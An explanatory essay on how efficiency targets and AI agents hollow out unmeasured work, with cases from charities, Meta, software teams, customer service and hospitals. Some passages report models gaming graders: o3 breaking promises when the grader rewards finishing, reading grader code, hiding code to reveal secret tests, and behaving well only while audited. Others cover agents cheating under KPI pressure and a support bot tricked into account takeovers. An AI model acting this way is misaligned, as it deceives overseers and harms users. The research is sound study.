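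*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when the leadership wants the task finished, and a model that follows its grader should do so more often when the grader wants it finished.

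The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so almost all of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The late version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

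Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose the style the grader preferred as training went on, while its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they also tested, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points. It was 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

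These results come from coding tasks and unfinished models, so they don't show how often a released product behaves this way. The grader in the documents was also part of a training process, whereas a charity's KPI comes from a manager. But if an agent treats the KPI as its grade, it has no reason to protect anything the KPI omits. It might even take care of unmeasured work while an auditor is checking for it, then neglect it afterwards.

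### How AI systems differ from human managers

The evidence for wider search comes mainly from programming, where agents have looked in places that task designers did not want them to look. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues cite this case and report that, in some of their own tests, versions of o3 searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples. It seems likely that an agent would also search a charity's budget more thoroughly than its finance director, since reading 300 budget lines takes an agent very little effort, but neither result shows this.

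An AI system can make cuts faster than a manager, but the damage takes just as long to appear. A building without maintenance decays at the same rate whether a person or an AI system cancelled the repairs. A manager who makes one cut a year may see the effects of the early cuts in time to stop, but an AI agent could make ten years' worth of cuts in a week, before those effects are visible.

Another proposed difference concerns staff who do useful work that nobody measures, like the tutors in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who prepare some lessons even without extra pay. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, they argue, institutions may drift away from what people want,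 and AI systems may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity could eventually lose its influence permanently.

Something similar could happen on a small scale at Eastgate. A tutor who notices that a child can't see the page may phone the parents, although the job description only mentions teaching. If an AI system takes over the teaching, these calls may stop because nobody knew they were part of the job. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of human participation is hard to recognize because human participation has never been absent. This also makes the effect hard to measure, and their case rests more on argument than data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the calls could stop without uninterrupted progress,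 because the system only has to be good enough to replace the tutor.

Human staff do not always protect unmeasured work either. In research on American policing, Eckhouse models how numerical monitoring can lead officers who care about the public interest to concentrate on work that does not serve it. An organization that already measures its staff closely may therefore have little unmeasured work left for AI to remove. Losses would probably be greatest where managers have trusted staff to use their own judgement and so have few records of what those staff do.

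Finally, many organizations may rely on the same model. Suppose 100 charities each have a 5% chance of making a particular harmful cut in a given year. If their managers decide independently, about five will make this mistake each year, and it would be very unusual for more than 15 to do so. If all 100 follow one model that has a 5% chance of recommending the cut, in most years none will make the mistake, but about once in 20 years all of them will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a town that loses all its tutoring charities at once can't send the children elsewhere.

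ODCV-Bench provides some evidence that even models from different companies tend to fail in the same situations. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the assistant was preparing a journal paper, but in only 4.5% when it was doing nearly identical technical work for an application to renew a government research grant. Buying from a different developer may therefore offer less protection than it seems. But human managers also copy one another, as charities do in the starvation cycle, so the comparison with 100 independent managers exaggerates the difference.

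### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a theory of what happens as AI systems take on more work than people can check. The theory compares two costs for every task. In its simplest form, the cost to automate is

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power

and the cost to verify is

cost to verify = wage × delay ÷ experience

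Delay is the time until somebody can tell whether the work was good. It ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a new company. A longer delay is worse because whoever approved the work is responsible for undiscovered errors in the meantime. Experience helps, since an expert can often predict a result without waiting for it.

A company automates a task when an agent is cheaper than a worker. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the budget for it. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that meet both conditions the "Safe Industrial Zone" and tasks that meet only the first the "Runaway Risk Zone". The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

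Suppose an organization has 100 tasks, and the harder ones also take longer to show results. With invented starting values, the formulas give:

| | Tasks cheaper to automate | Tasks affordable to check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Computing power doubles | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| It doubles, and experience falls by a quarter | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| It doubles, and results appear twice as fast | 100 | 80 | 20 |

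The gap can be misleading when the two totals cover different tasks. If an organization can automate 50 tasks but can only afford to check 50 others, the gap is zero even though it can't afford to check any of the automated work. Catalini and colleagues recognize this problem and identify the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check as the source of danger.

Their theory predicts that the gap will grow. More computing power makes automation cheaper, while every correction an expert makes becomes training data for the next system. Automation also removes the routine work through which beginners become experts. Companies may still use agents they can't check, because the company keeps the savings and other people bear much of the cost of failure. The amount of harmful work that results is

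(1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × agent work

Alignment here measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents follow what people want. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, alignment is 0.9 and people can check 40% of the work, 60 hours produce output that looks useful but isn't. One of the paper's examples is an educational AI that keeps students satisfied by giving them answers, so they learn less. If such work spreads far enough, it leads to a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high while its real usefulness and people's control over it decline.

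These conclusions come from a model and depend above all on the assumption that checking will continue to require scarce human time. This is partly a matter of definition, because under the theory, a check that becomes measurable, such as an automated software test, counts as work that machines can do. Human checking is then whatever remains, so it will always look essential, but how much will remain is an open question.

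Companies could also use one AI system to check another. Catalini and colleagues argue that this creates false confidence, because an agent and a checker with similar training have the same blind spots. If an agent makes 100 errors, a checker that misses 10% at random lets 10 through, but one that makes the same mistakes as the agent might let 80 through. Catalini and colleagues assume in their theory that the penalty for such overlap is large.

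ODCV-Bench allows a rough test of this assumption. After the main experiment, the researchers asked each model to judge its own runs. Eleven models had committed 298 violations in total, and they identified 247 of these (about 83%) as unethical. Because each model was checking itself, the overlap in blind spots should have been as large as possible, yet most violations did not fall into a shared blind spot. However, other AI models had decided what counted as a violation, so the 298 exclude anything that all of them missed. No humans reviewed the runs, so we don't know whether human judges would have done better.

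AI checkers also help less with hollowing out than with cheating. A checker can see falsified data in the record of a run, but if a charity cuts maintenance, the harm may take years to appear. A cheaper checker does not shorten that wait unless it can predict the harm.

### Getting what is easy to measure

An earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It argues that machine learning will help people pursue easily measured goals much more than other goals. A system can learn to persuade someone by trial and error because the person's agreement can be measured quickly. Learning to help someone discover the truth this way is much harder, because no score shows whether they have. Similarly, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. As AI systems run more of society, figures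 for wealth, crime and life satisfaction could all improve while people lose the ability to tell whether the figures are true.

One reason to doubt this is that people often notice when optimization produces nonsense. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. When he later used it to plan a diet, the computer's plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

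But the computer could only recommend a diet, and anyone could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was a mistake. An agent that can cancel contracts may act before anyone objects, and shorter notes between tutors don't look obviously wrong.

Another objection, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the damage. His example was social media companies manipulating users to get more clicks. Christiano also wrote that people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A single charity is also easier to rescue than a society. If Eastgate loses its unmeasured capacity, donors can still compare it with other charities, at least until those charities adopt the same system.

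### How AI could improve the metrics

Organizations rely on poor proxies partly because good measures are expensive, and AI may change that. Catalini and colleagues describe AI as a way to expand measurement, since it can turn speech, images and written notes into data. Their formula shows why this matters, since in the last row of the table above, faster results closed most of the gap that extra computing power had opened.

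Suppose Eastgate tests its 625 pupils twice a year, and each test takes a trained tester an hour, at $30 an hour. That costs $37,500 a year, almost 4% of the charity's budget. If software could listen to a child read and estimate the reading level for $2, the same tests would cost $2,500. Eastgate could then judge itself by the cost of bringing a child up to level instead of by its overhead ratio.

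This would be a much better metric, but it would not remove the problem of delay. Before Eastgate cut its training, it spent $1,600 for each child it brought up to level. Right after the cut, while the tutors still had their skills, the figure would fall to about $1,333, and it would rise to $2,000 only later. An agent told to minimize this year's cost per child would still cancel the training. Cheap tests would be more useful if Eastgate ran them every month and compared the pupils of trained and untrained tutors, because it could then estimate the value of training before deciding whether to cut it.

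Better models may also be able to infer a metric's purpose. For example, a capable agent could infer that a donor who asks for low overhead wants more children to read, and would not want Eastgate to abandon a training program that works. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 show that a model can work under pressure to meet a KPI without breaking rules, and most of the other models could identify their own misconduct when asked.

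Understanding alone is not enough, because those other models broke the rules anyway. The late version of o3 is a further warning, since a model good at inferring what people want can also be good at inferring what its grader will reward. A manager could still use a model's judgement by asking it to list what each proposed cut might damage. But the model can only warn about work that appears in information it can access, and Eastgate's calendar shows the hours tutors spend helping each other as free time.

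## What have companies found when AI raised output or cut service costs?

Companies that used AI to write more software often found that measured output grew much faster than improvements for customers. Incidents and repair work usually grew too, although not always faster than output. In customer service, Klarna began hiring people again after deciding it had focused too much on cost, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts. Other companies maintained or improved quality. Most companies had no comparison group, so their figures rarely separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

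### Meta's plan to replace staff with agents

In January 2026, Meta executives drew up a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, Reuters reported that August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Meta called the plan Project OT, for Organization Transformation. In planning exercises, executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five people, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, and at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. Meta planned two rounds of cuts, for May and November.

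On the night of May 19, hours before Meta's first round of layoffs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta still laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, the next day. It also moved 7,000 others to AI projects, according to a source quoted in NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course, but by then employees were in open revolt and internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for.

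The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* gives the main figures from Meta's internal posts:

| Internal figure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time staff spent dealing with those incidents | +70% |

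*Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026), a Chinese account, gives the last figure as "as much as" 70%, so it may be a maximum. An internal post in April warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that some scenarios involved cuts of up to 60%, but said those scenarios covered only certain teams and always included the option of moving people to other work. It said it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company or assumed it would carry out every scenario. It declined to comment on the internal data. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as expected, and predicted benefits within three to six months.

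### How the denominator decides the verdict

The same figures can make Meta's software look much more reliable or slightly less so. If each total was 100 a year earlier, Meta now has 320 code changes, 136 user-facing changes, 140 incidents and 170 hours of incident work. Dividing one by another gives:

| Ratio | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per code change | 140 ÷ 320 | −56% |
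| Incidents per user-facing change | 140 ÷ 136 | +3% |
| Incident work per code change | 170 ÷ 320 | −47% |
| Incident work per user-facing change | 170 ÷ 136 | +25% |
| Incident work per incident | 170 ÷ 140 | +21% |

If an agent splits one piece of work into three smaller changes, incidents per change fall by two thirds even if the finished software is identical. The drop of more than half in the first row therefore doesn't necessarily show that the agents made the software safer. A charity's accountant can similarly improve an overhead ratio by recording a cost in a different category.

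User-facing changes are a better denominator for measuring what customers got, but they leave out useful work that users may never notice, such as fixing security holes or replacing old components in internal platforms. Meta's code changes could therefore have grown faster than its features without the difference being waste. Users also experience the total number of incidents, which rose 40% regardless of the denominator chosen.

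These ratios are meaningful only if the figures cover the same systems, and they may not. The 220% figure covers internal platforms and infrastructure, while the incidents may come from across the company. Meta also had no comparison group of similar teams without agents, so nobody knows how many incidents it would have had without the agents.

The reorganization is another possible cause. TechSpot reports that some engineering units had lost up to 30% of their staff through layoffs and transfers by the end of May. But infrastructure teams had raised reliability concerns as early as March, before the layoffs, so the May cuts can't have caused the earliest problems.

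Smaller teams may also have lost capacity that these figures don't include. For *The Pulse*, the software writer Gergely Orosz spoke to Meta teams whose key engineers had moved to AI training work and taken critical knowledge with them. Orosz estimates that a healthy rota for responding to urgent faults needs at least six engineers. A pod of five is too small for that, and if two people are on holiday and one is ill, only two are left to do all the work. The estimate is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement, but a team that has lost this much slack is in the same position as a tutoring charity with no spare hours.

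### Evidence from other software teams

A larger dataset shows a similar gap between code and finished products. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes research by Demirer and colleagues on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The researchers estimated that commits, which are saved sets of code changes, increased by 40% with AI tools that complete a line of code, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they had autonomous ones. At that last stage, the number of projects had risen by only 50% and releases by 30%.

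Releases per commit therefore fell by about 54%, close to the 58% fall in user-facing changes per code change at Meta. But commits and releases vary in size, so neither ratio measures how much work was wasted. A 30% rise in releases is a substantial gain, and would disappoint a company mainly if it had cut staff expecting a 180% rise.

Releasing software more often is worth less if it breaks more often. DORA, a Google research program, surveys software professionals every year about both. TechTarget's *Google DORA* explains that it groups its measures into throughput, which concerns speed and efficiency, and instability, which concerns the quality and reliability of releases. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) lists the five measures:

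- how often a team deploys changes
- how long a change takes to reach users
- what share of changes fail
- how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment
- how much of its deployment is unplanned rework.

In 2024, DORA linked greater use of AI to a 7.2% decline in stability and a smaller decline in throughput. It suggested that AI might be leading developers to make bigger changes at once, which are harder to check. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) instead linked AI adoption to higher throughput, but still to more instability.

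The 2025 results were otherwise mostly favourable to AI. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's estimate that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses AI more will report higher personal effectiveness and better organizational performance, but also more instability. These results are self-reported, and DORA's statistical adjustments can't rule out that better-run companies adopted AI sooner. The instability finding has the same problem, so a reader who accepts one result should take the other just as seriously.

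Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed activity records instead of opinions. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organizations' delivery measures stayed flat. A pull request is a proposed code change that people or automated tests can check before it joins the main code. Developers therefore merged about 64% more pull requests per completed task, so a manager who counts pull requests would greatly overestimate the gain in completed tasks.

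The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites a 2026 DORA report as linking AI adoption to 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents a month. If both figures described the same teams' totals, the number of monthly pull requests would have fallen by more than half, because 1.6 ÷ 3.42 is about 0.47. Faros AI found the opposite. The two figures may average over teams differently, but the 242% is not a safe basis for a decision.

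The same post gives a more modest estimate from DORA's model, in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. A team that makes 100 changes a month at the old rate has five failures to fix. If AI doubles its output to 200 changes, it has 12 at the new rate. A team with no spare time would struggle to fix the extra seven.

In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. It would be surprising if the tools had become that much less useful while the models improved. Developers may now be comparing themselves with last year, when they already had AI, instead of with working without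 it. Or checking AI output may take up more of the time that AI saves, which would fit Catalini and colleagues' theory.

### Two companies that tried to keep quality steady

Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, has published unusually detailed records. In August 2025, its founders asked every employee to aim to double their productivity within a year. In Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the company reports that the number of changes merged on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its incidents followed a less regular pattern:

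| | 2024 average | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per quarter | 18.5 | 32 | 53 |
| Merged changes, compared with baseline | 1 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Incidents per change, compared with baseline | 1 | about 0.7 | about 1.15 |

The second-quarter figure for changes includes Honeycomb's adjustment for weeks when it paused merging and for an unusually busy January. From the first quarter alone, the company could have concluded that AI had made each change about 30% less likely to cause an incident, but in the second quarter each change looked about 15% more likely to cause one. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with the number of changes, which is reasonable given how much the quarters differ.

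Honeycomb also reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. It credits precautions that predate the agents, including reviews, barriers between components, limited access rights, and switches that turn features on gradually. These precautions are capacity in the sense used here, and a company that had cut them to save money might have had a worse result with the same agents. But the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them, and Honeycomb warns of burnout. Over the same period, the company also hired people, invested more in its internal platform and changed the kind of work it did, so it does not attribute the whole increase in output to AI.

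Spotify had a similar increase. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty changes. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology and platforms, writes that the difficulty was the pace of change, not badly written AI code.

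Another issue of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* includes a customer's less flattering account of Spotify, describing repeated outages in its service for podcast creators and improvements that the company promised after the first outage but did not deliver before the next. One customer's complaint does not show that AI caused the outages or that they were typical. But it does concern whether creators still trust the service enough to stay, which a count of merged changes would not measure.

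Spotify also automates the kind of maintenance that organizations under pressure tend to neglect. Its developers' biggest frustration was migration, which means moving software from an old component to a new one. Spotify built a system to make such changes across thousands of components at once. The company says in *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* that it has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them without human review.

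Readers cannot tell from the number of merged changes how many caused faults. Much of this system also predates today's agents. Orosz reports that experiments with AI maintenance at Anthropic and the software company Linear worked better than people might have expected not long ago, but that the code still needed review.

### Targets for using AI

Some companies set targets for AI use. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling employees that AI use would count in performance reviews and that teams wanting more staff would first have to explain why AI could not do the work. A company might reasonably do this to get people past the awkward first weeks with a new tool. But AI use is an input, and employees can increase it without improving anything.

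AI use is also hard to measure. In Honeycomb's records from spring 2026, about 95% of engineers used AI, but the company could trace it in only 75% of new lines of code and 63% of pull requests. The last two figures are minimums because one of the heaviest users had switched off the label that marks code as written with AI. That engineer used 199 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in 30 days, but the code records showed no sign of AI, so the engineer would have ranked last if Honeycomb had rewarded people according to those labels.

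Output targets have a similar problem. Honeycomb's founders had asked for productivity to double, and it more than doubled when measured by merges on peak days. But the median engineer's output rose only about 45% from its level in the months before a more capable model arrived in February 2026, and most of the gain came from the busiest engineers. Some AI-written changes also replaced changes that people would otherwise have written. Honeycomb calls the merge count a coarse measure of input and says it would rather judge itself by results for users.

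### The containment rate in customer service

Companies that use AI to answer customers often track the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person:

containment rate = contacts that never reach a person ÷ all contacts

A high rate saves money because staff cost more than software. The formula counts customers who gave up the same as customers whose problems the bot solved.

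Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company. The bot costs $0.50 per contact, and a conversation with a member of staff costs another $6. At first, customers can easily ask for a person. The company then hides that option, and half the customers who would have used it give up:

| | Easy to reach a person | Hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| A person solves the problem | 300 | 150 |
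| The customer gives up | 100 | 250 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 85% |
| Total cost | $2,300 | $1,400 |
| Cost per solved problem | $2.56 | $1.87 |
| Share of problems solved | 90% | 75% |

The containment rate rose by 15 points, although the bot did not improve. Even the cost per solved problem fell, because the company stopped helping some of the customers who were most expensive to help. Cost per solved problem is a better measure than containment because it compares cost with a real result, but it still leaves out the 150 people who left without an answer. The company saved $900 by not helping them, or $6 each. The change was a mistake if each unhappy customer costs the company more than $6 in lost business.

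Repeat contacts can distort the rate further. If 100 customers who gave up try again the next day and give up again, the company has 800 contained contacts out of 1,100, and its rate rises from 70% to 73%. To count solved problems instead, the company usually has to ask customers whether their problems were solved or audit a sample of conversations.

In June 2026, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. According to Tina, they claimed that an account had been stolen and asked the bot to send the verification code to an email address they controlled. If no employee took part, the containment rate would count these conversations as successes. A human agent might also have been fooled, but might have questioned a new email address for the Obama White House.

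### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported one of the best-known early successes. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. It also said that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

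These were better measures than containment alone. A customer with an unsolved problem often comes back, so a drop in repeat inquiries is a good sign, although it could also mean that more people gave up. The comparisons of time and satisfaction are weaker evidence. If the assistant takes the easy questions and staff take the hard ones, the assistant will be faster and could match their customer satisfaction scores even if it would do worse on the same questions.

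In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organizing this work, and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible hours, and said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Siemiatkowski did not publish the data behind his judgement, so outsiders can't tell how far quality had fallen or which customers noticed.

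Klarna kept using the assistant after the change of policy. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than before the change, and had saved $60 million. The company had decided it needed some human capacity alongside the software, a smaller reversal than headlines about a return to human service implied.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. It had announced the cuts in July 2025, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

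In August, the bank cancelled the cuts and apologized. It said its initial assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant. It let the affected employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

The bank's own figure was a reason for caution from the start. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 workers, or nine per working day. Unless the calls were very long, handling them probably took far fewer than 45 full-time workers. The bank may have expected other savings, but an average weekly reduction also doesn't show how many staff it needs on its busiest day. The error came to light within weeks because the workers had a union that could challenge the decision. At a company without one, the first evidence might have been customers waiting longer on the phone.

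### Companies that improved quality

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Some agents got the assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it during the same period.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better at the job. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, which suggests that agents did not gain speed by rushing them. The model behind the assistant was much weaker than current ones, so a newer one might help more. But the result does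 not support cutting staff and letting the software answer customers alone, because every customer in the study still dealt with a person.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days than those interviewed by a human.

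The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Meta's or Klarna's. The company also checked what happened after the AI interviews, instead of counting how many were completed. But thirty days is a short time in a job, and the recruiters who made the decisions had years of interviewing practice that the next generation may not get.

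## What can AI efficiency targets remove from health care and public services?

Efficiency targets can remove the spare beds that a hospital needs in a bad week, and the people who check whether a decision suits a particular patient or claimant. In the best-documented cases, managers or ministers wanted to save money, and software, some of it very simple, let them do so faster and with less review. Targets can also do good. England's four-hour limit for emergency departments probably saved thousands of lives, though it also led to unnecessary hospital admissions.

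### Why a full hospital is a slow one

In a simple model, a hospital unit has one bed. Patients arrive at random and stay for random lengths of time, and anyone who finds the bed taken joins a queue. Utilization, written ρ, is the share of time the bed is in use. T is the average time from arrival to going home, measured in multiples of the average stay.

A new patient needs one average stay for their own treatment, and waits one average stay for each patient ahead. If L is the average number of patients in the unit and its queue,

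T = 1 + L

L also equals the rate at which patients arrive multiplied by the time each one spends there, which in these units is

L = ρ × T

Combining the two gives

T = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

The average time a patient spends in the system, T, is 5 times the average stay at 80% utilization, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Going from 80% to 90% lets the unit treat 12.5% more patients but doubles T. Going from 90% to 95% adds only about 6% more patients and doubles T again.

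A surge makes the difference much larger. If 10% more patients arrive, a unit that ran at 80% now runs at 88%, and T eventually rises from 5 to about 8. A unit that ran at 90% now runs at 99%, and T rises towards 100. A unit that ran at 95% now receives more patients than it can treat, and the queue grows until the surge ends.

If a hospital rewards an AI scheduler for occupancy, every empty bed lowers the scheduler's score, so it fills cancelled slots and brings planned operations forward. Emergency patients then wait longer for beds, but those waits appear in the emergency department's figures, which don't affect the scheduler's score. Occupancy also counts a patient who is ready to leave the same as one who needs treatment, so the scheduler could raise its score by delaying discharges.

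Real hospitals have many beds, which helps a great deal, because a patient can take whichever bed comes free first. If the average stay is five days, the standard formula for several beds gives these average waits for admission:

| Occupancy | 1 bed | 10 beds | 100 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 days | 1 day | 7 minutes |
| 90% | 45 days | 3.3 days | 2.6 hours |
| 95% | 95 days | 8.3 days | 12 hours |

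No single occupancy target suits both a large pool of interchangeable beds and a small unit. A hospital with 100 interchangeable beds could run at 90% without much trouble, but a ten-bed unit at 90% is already in difficulty. A large hospital is partly a collection of small units because patients can't use every bed. A child, for example, can't take a bed in adult intensive care.

Hospital staff also treat the sickest patients first, postpone planned operations and send people home sooner when the wards are full. These responses, which the formula leaves out, keep real waits well below those in the table, but some patients wait longer for planned operations or have less time to recover in hospital.

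### A forecast of recovery time becomes a target

In the United States, insurers also have a reason to shorten stays. Medicare is the government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. By 2023, more than half of those eligible had chosen a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a set payment for each member and keeps what it doesn't spend. The insurer can require prior authorization, meaning it must approve certain care before paying for it. Insurers often require this for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

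The company naviHealth developed nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a forecast of 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

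A forecast of this kind can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days and the other half need 24. The average is 17. If the insurer stops paying at 17 days, half the patients lose a week of care they needed, and the average stay falls to 13.5 days. If the company then retrained the model on those stays, its forecasts would get shorter too, as they did at Eastgate. The complaints about nH Predict don't depend on such retraining.

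Those complaints concern how the company used the number. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and the details come from reporting by the health news site STAT. For a patient projected to stay 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a staff member could keep one patient longer only by sending another home early.

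The capacity at stake was professional discretion, which lets a clinician give a patient who is recovering slowly more time. Patients and their families could notice its loss first because they received the denials. Former employees then described the pressure to journalists.

### What the Senate investigators found

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's figures show how an average can hide a change:

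| Share of prior authorization requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Insurers had to report only their overall denial rate. Post-acute care accounts for a small share of all requests, so denials for nursing facilities could rise ninefold while the reported rate barely changed.

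The increase was steepest as UnitedHealthcare automated parts of its review process and transferred post-acute care to naviHealth, which suggests a connection. The first full year of that arrangement was 2022. In early 2021, a company committee also discussed a separate model that identified which requests could be approved automatically and which needed a person. In tests, this model had led to faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, denials rose because reviewers found evidence that had been missed the first time. This may be true, in which case some earlier approvals were mistakes. To find out, the company would have had to check how the denied patients recovered, because the number of denials doesn't show whether reviews became better or just harsher.

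UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not make prior authorization decisions about admission to facilities, and that an internal presentation was wrong if it implied otherwise. The company has also maintained that only human reviewers could issue final denials, and nothing in the minutes contradicts this. The Senate staff cite media reports that reviewers had to follow the algorithm, but did not establish this independently. Still, human review is weak protection if reviewers have targets that depend on the algorithm's output.

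UnitedHealthcare's authorization requests for home care rose fourfold. Critics saw home care as a cheaper substitute for nursing facilities, but the company said it had begun requiring authorization where it previously hadn't, Medicare had halved the standard payment period for home care, and patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The first two changes would increase requests without any change in care. The third is harder to reconcile with the 1.3% fall in home care use under traditional Medicare in 2022.

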